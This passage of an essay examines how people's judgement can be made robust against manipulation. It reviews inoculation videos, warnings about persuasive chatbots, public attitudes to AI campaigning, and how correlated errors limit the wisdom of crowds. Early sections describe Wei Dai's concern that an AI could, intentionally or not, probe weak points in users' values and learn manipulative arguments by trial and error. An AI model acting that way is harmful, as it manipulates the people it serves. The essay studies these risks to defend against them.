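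Pettigrew argues that the government should pass laws instead of nudging people on matters that are its business. Laws can be harsh, and they change attitudes too. But people who dislike a law usually know it exists and still have the values that made them dislike it, so they can campaign for its repeal.

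## Can people's judgement be made harder to manipulate?

A government that can't justify choosing its citizens' values could still help them resist other people's attempts to choose for them, without deciding what anyone should conclude. The aim is robust judgement, meaning beliefs and values that withstand manipulation, pressure and unfamiliar circumstances.

A person with robust judgement resists bad reasons but still responds to good ones, so a fair test has to include both. Someone who never changes her mind is impossible to manipulate but also impossible to correct. Suppose a woman reads ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true and five of the false. After a course on misinformation, she believes five of the true and two of the false. The course has made her more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. If she still believed eight of the true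 headlines and only two of the false, her judgement would have improved.

### Values in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suspects that human judgement is more fragile than it appears in everyday life. Machine-learning systems often work well on material like their training data and fail on anything else. Engineers can also design inputs that make a system fail, such as a photograph altered slightly so that the system misidentifies it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of such problems.

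One of Dai's examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves seemingly conscious creatures. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if she saves the game first but never plans to resume it, or if identical copies are running elsewhere? Human instincts developed in a narrow range of situations, and this one is far outside that range.

Values could go wrong in this way without anyone intending it. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what its user liked most might in effect search for weak points in the user's values. It might come up with an irresistible game or a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument.

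When manipulation is deliberate, Dai thinks the attacker has an advantage. A manipulator can easily check whether a target has accepted the new values, so an AI can learn what works by trial and error. A defender has no equally simple way to tell manipulation from useful information. Cutting off all contact with other people would keep manipulators out, but it would also stop a person's moral development.

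The British chatbot experiments partly support this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could train a model to pick persuasive replies because they could measure changes in opinion. But that training added only 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, and their arguments were still far from irresistible.

Other AI safety researchers replied to Dai that people can reason through unfamiliar situations, and that human reasoning has coped with environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Dai agrees that instinct and reasoning can check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and Dai suggests that Nazism and cults succeeded by exploiting such failures. Dai's argument gives a reason to expect weak points in human values, but no estimate of how many there are or how hard they would be to find.

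It also needs a standard for what counts as damage. A reply in *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that one ethical system can regard a change as corruption while another regards it as improvement. Researchers who try to protect people in practice mostly avoid this problem by teaching them to recognise misleading tactics, whatever cause the tactics serve.

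### Vaccinating people against tricks

Psychological inoculation is modeled on vaccination. It warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the trick, and explains what is wrong with it.

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five short videos about emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised studies with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising these techniques and at telling trustworthy content from untrustworthy. When the team ran videos as YouTube adverts, viewers did about 5 to 10 per cent better than a control group at identifying the technique in a headline.

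A later test on Instagram found a larger effect. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. They then asked some users which technique a frightening headline used. Of those who had watched at least half the video, 60 per cent answered correctly, compared with 38 per cent of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66 and 44 per cent.

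Those 21 or 22 points probably overstate the benefit. Only 12 per cent of the people shown the video watched half of it, and they may already have been more attentive than the control group. At most about 1 per cent of the people polled replied. The poll used a single headline with two possible answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma", so someone who remembered only that the video was about fear would have answered correctly. It included no neutral headline, so it couldn't show whether viewers had started to see manipulation where there was none.

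People also recognise a trick more easily when a researcher asks about it than when they have to notice it unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, put the emotional language video into a simulated feed where participants could like and share posts. When the feed contained real posts, the video had almost no effect. When the feed contained a mix of invented examples of five manipulation techniques, the video had no effect on sharing. Participants shared fewer manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was an invented one from the material on emotional language.

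A British experiment by McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), reported in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, had more encouraging results. It showed 2,430 people real misinformation in a simulated feed, and inoculation reduced engagement with it more than labelling posts as false did. Inoculation can therefore change how people behave in a feed, but not reliably.

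In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues tested two video advertising campaigns aimed at 967,640 users on X and found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. This does not settle whether the adverts work, because X showed them to only about 7.5 per cent of the accounts. If the adverts had cut the sharing of unreliable news by 10 per cent among people who saw them, the average across all the targeted users would have fallen by only 0.75 per cent, which would be very hard to detect.

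### More discerning, or only more suspicious?

Critics reanalysed early studies of two online games, Bad News and Go Viral!, which teach players how misinformation works. They found that players had become more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true from false. In four later attempts to repeat a Bad News experiment, playing the game reduced belief in true tweets about as much as in false ones.

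The dispute is partly about how to measure discernment. Researchers often use the gap between people's average ratings of true and false items, but Philip Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, warns that suspicion alone can change this gap. Suppose a trusting man believes 93 per cent of true headlines and 69 per cent of false ones, a gap of 24 points. If he becomes more suspicious but remains equally able to tell true headlines from false ones, he might believe 69 per cent of the true ones and 31 per cent of the false ones, which widens the gap to 38 points.

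A better measure is the chance that he finds a randomly chosen true headline more believable than a randomly chosen false one. In this example it is about 76 per cent both before and after.

*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) used methods of this kind to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* calls this result a direct rebuttal to an earlier reanalysis of eight studies.

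The larger analysis deserves more weight, although two of its authors, van der Linden and Lewandowsky, helped develop the videos. It weakens the charge that the videos merely make people more suspicious, but it doesn't resolve Wang and colleagues' doubt about whether people use the skill unprompted.

A campaign that taught everyone to be more suspicious could do harm by making people doubt more true claims. According to the John Templeton Foundation, the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and two colleagues argue that people are already quite good at telling true from false, and that bias more often makes them doubt truths than believe falsehoods.

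### Warning people about the chatbot

The inoculation videos were designed for headlines and posts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short written warning for conversations with AI. The warning told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked with a chatbot that argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions.

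In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the chatbots' effect on people's views by 48 per cent. The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. One figure can't be converted directly into the other because the chatbots moved opinion by very different amounts on different issues. Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection.

The warning barely changed people's trust in generative AI as a whole, so it didn't simply turn them against the technology. But Orchinik and Rand leave to later research whether it would also make people ignore a balanced chatbot, because every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade. Most of these issues have reasonable arguments on both sides, so some participants may have resisted arguments worth considering.

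This happened in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment in which DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to stay truthful while trying to correct beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a citizen. Before the conversation, some of the 2,144 participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The strongest version of this warning added true information about donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI.

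With that version, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale instead of 1.20, a 28 per cent weaker correction. The share who gave up the belief entirely fell from 34 to 22 per cent. The chatbot had the same instructions as before, but these participants wrote more and argued back more, which might look like critical thinking. Some caution towards a possibly biased source is reasonable, but this warning made people harder to correct. A politician who calls a chatbot partisan may therefore protect supporters from accurate information as well as from propaganda.

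A neutral notice that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect in the same experiment. Orchinik and Rand's general warning may have worked better because it mentioned deliberate manipulation, while the neutral notice described a flaw that companies try to correct.

Longer training may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. The lesson made them less susceptible to persuasive AI in several realistic situations. They also rated their understanding of AI more highly afterwards, but neither those ratings nor their trust in AI predicted who resisted persuasion. It is unclear why the lesson worked, and how well people think they understand AI may be a poor guide to how well they can resist its persuasion.

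### Disliking AI campaigners

People may need less protection if they already object to AI that tries to change their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. The campaign disagreed with them on the issue. The scenario varied whether they would talk with a human or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade them.

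The table shows the average difference between AI and human outreach on seven-point scales.

| Reaction | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable the outreach is | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation behind it | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Sense of threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Willingness to take part | No clear difference | No clear difference |

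People thought worse of campaigns that used AI, but were about as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human. Campaigns therefore have reason to worry about their reputation, but this disapproval gives voters only weak protection. People were reacting to an imagined conversation, and might react differently to a real one.

The penalty also doesn't show that people judge arguments well. Participants judged AI outreach more harshly even when its stated aim was to inform. A campaign could avoid the penalty by hiding the chatbot's purpose, as Velez and colleagues did.

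### Protecting a whole population

Defensive messages, like persuasive ones, have little effect on a population if few people take them in. If a warning cuts a chatbot's effect by 48 per cent but only 12 per cent of people take it in, the average effect across the population falls by about 6 per cent. The Instagram campaign reached people cheaply, at $8.25 for every thousand times the advert appeared and about 16 cents for each person who watched half the video, but most people scrolled past it.

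A chatbot company could put a warning at the top of every conversation for almost nothing. A company that wanted to steer its users would have a good reason not to, so governments would probably have to require it. Users might also stop noticing a warning they saw every day.

It is unclear how long protection lasts. Orchinik and Rand measured people's views immediately after one conversation. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect of the emotional language video disappeared within 48 hours, whereas the shorter Instagram video seemed to work for five months. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a single simple lesson may be easier to remember. Another possible explanation is that more motivated users were more likely to answer the later poll.

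Reminders can help. In one experiment, a booster that refreshed people's memory of the lesson preserved the whole effect of a video for 30 days, according to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*. Showing the original video again preserved about 86 per cent of it. Many participants dropped out of these studies, up to 60 per cent in one, so the exact figures are uncertain.

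Protection may also miss the people who need it most. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than those who skip it. In both countries, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found the strongest objections to AI campaigning among people who already saw AI as risky. If only cautious people become more cautious, the average improves but the easiest targets are no harder to manipulate. The evidence on warnings is more reassuring, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found no reliable differences by party, strength of partisanship, trust in AI or knowledge of the topic.

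Persuaders can also change their methods. Most inoculation teaches people to spot tricks such as scapegoating and emotional language, but the most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments mainly made large numbers of factual claims. Learning to notice words like "terrifying" does not particularly help someone who is given 25 calm claims about housing, several of them false.

It therefore matters whether training protects people against tricks it didn't cover. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) found that a 15-minute game helped people resist real viral misinformation that used the techniques the game taught. Wang and colleagues found only weak signs of protection against other techniques. Checking a fact-heavy chatbot's claims would be a more direct defence, but few people will check 25 of them in the middle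 of a conversation.

### How differences protect a population

A population can also be robust because its members make different mistakes. If many people estimate the cost of a new railway, some will guess too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel out in the average. How well this works depends on how far their errors are related:

variance of the average judgement = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

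Here *n* is the number of people, and σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of each person's error (the SD squared). The correlation between any two people's errors is ρ (rho). It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake.

The formula comes from adding the *n* individual variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between one person's error and another's, each equal to ρσ², then dividing by *n*². As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays. With a million people and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.1000009σ², about the same as the 0.1σ² that ten people with unrelated errors would give.

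| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth | 1 million people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If each person's error has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average of a million independent judgements typically misses by about 0.02 points. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the average typically misses by about 6.3 points, which is about as accurate as averaging 10 independent judgements. Adding more people would hardly help, but halving the correlation would raise that equivalent number to 20.

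A shared chatbot, newspaper or textbook can create such a correlation even if it makes no individual's judgement noticeably worse. This is one reason to worry about homogenisation by AI. If people use a variety of chatbots, deliberate steering is also limited, because a slanted chatbot reaches fewer of them.

People with different opinions can still be manipulated in the same way if they share the same weaknesses. Coppock found that arguments usually move Republicans and Democrats in the same direction, so one misleading argument might work on both. Image-recognition systems have a similar problem, since a picture that fools one system often fools others with a different design. A population is better protected when its members hear from different sources and check claims in different ways.

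The formula also assumes there is a correct answer. A railway has a real cost, but people disagree about what would count as an error in someone's values. Differences in values can still be useful, because after a campaign has changed most people's minds, the people it didn't sway can object and argue for reversing the change.

### When differences are a danger

Averaging out errors doesn't help when one person can act alone. Suppose 100 laboratories each consider a dangerous experiment, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one laboratory goes ahead (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance would be only 1 per cent if they all made the same mistake or none did. Similarly, other people's good judgement does not stop a member of the apocalyptic residual who already has the means to act.

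Independent judgement can also make it harder to agree on a safeguard. Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty that would make them all safer, and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising this. If they judge independently and all ten must agree, the treaty has a 35 per cent chance of passing. If six votes were enough to bind everyone, the chance would be more than 99 per cent, but countries seldom let a majority bind them on matters of security.
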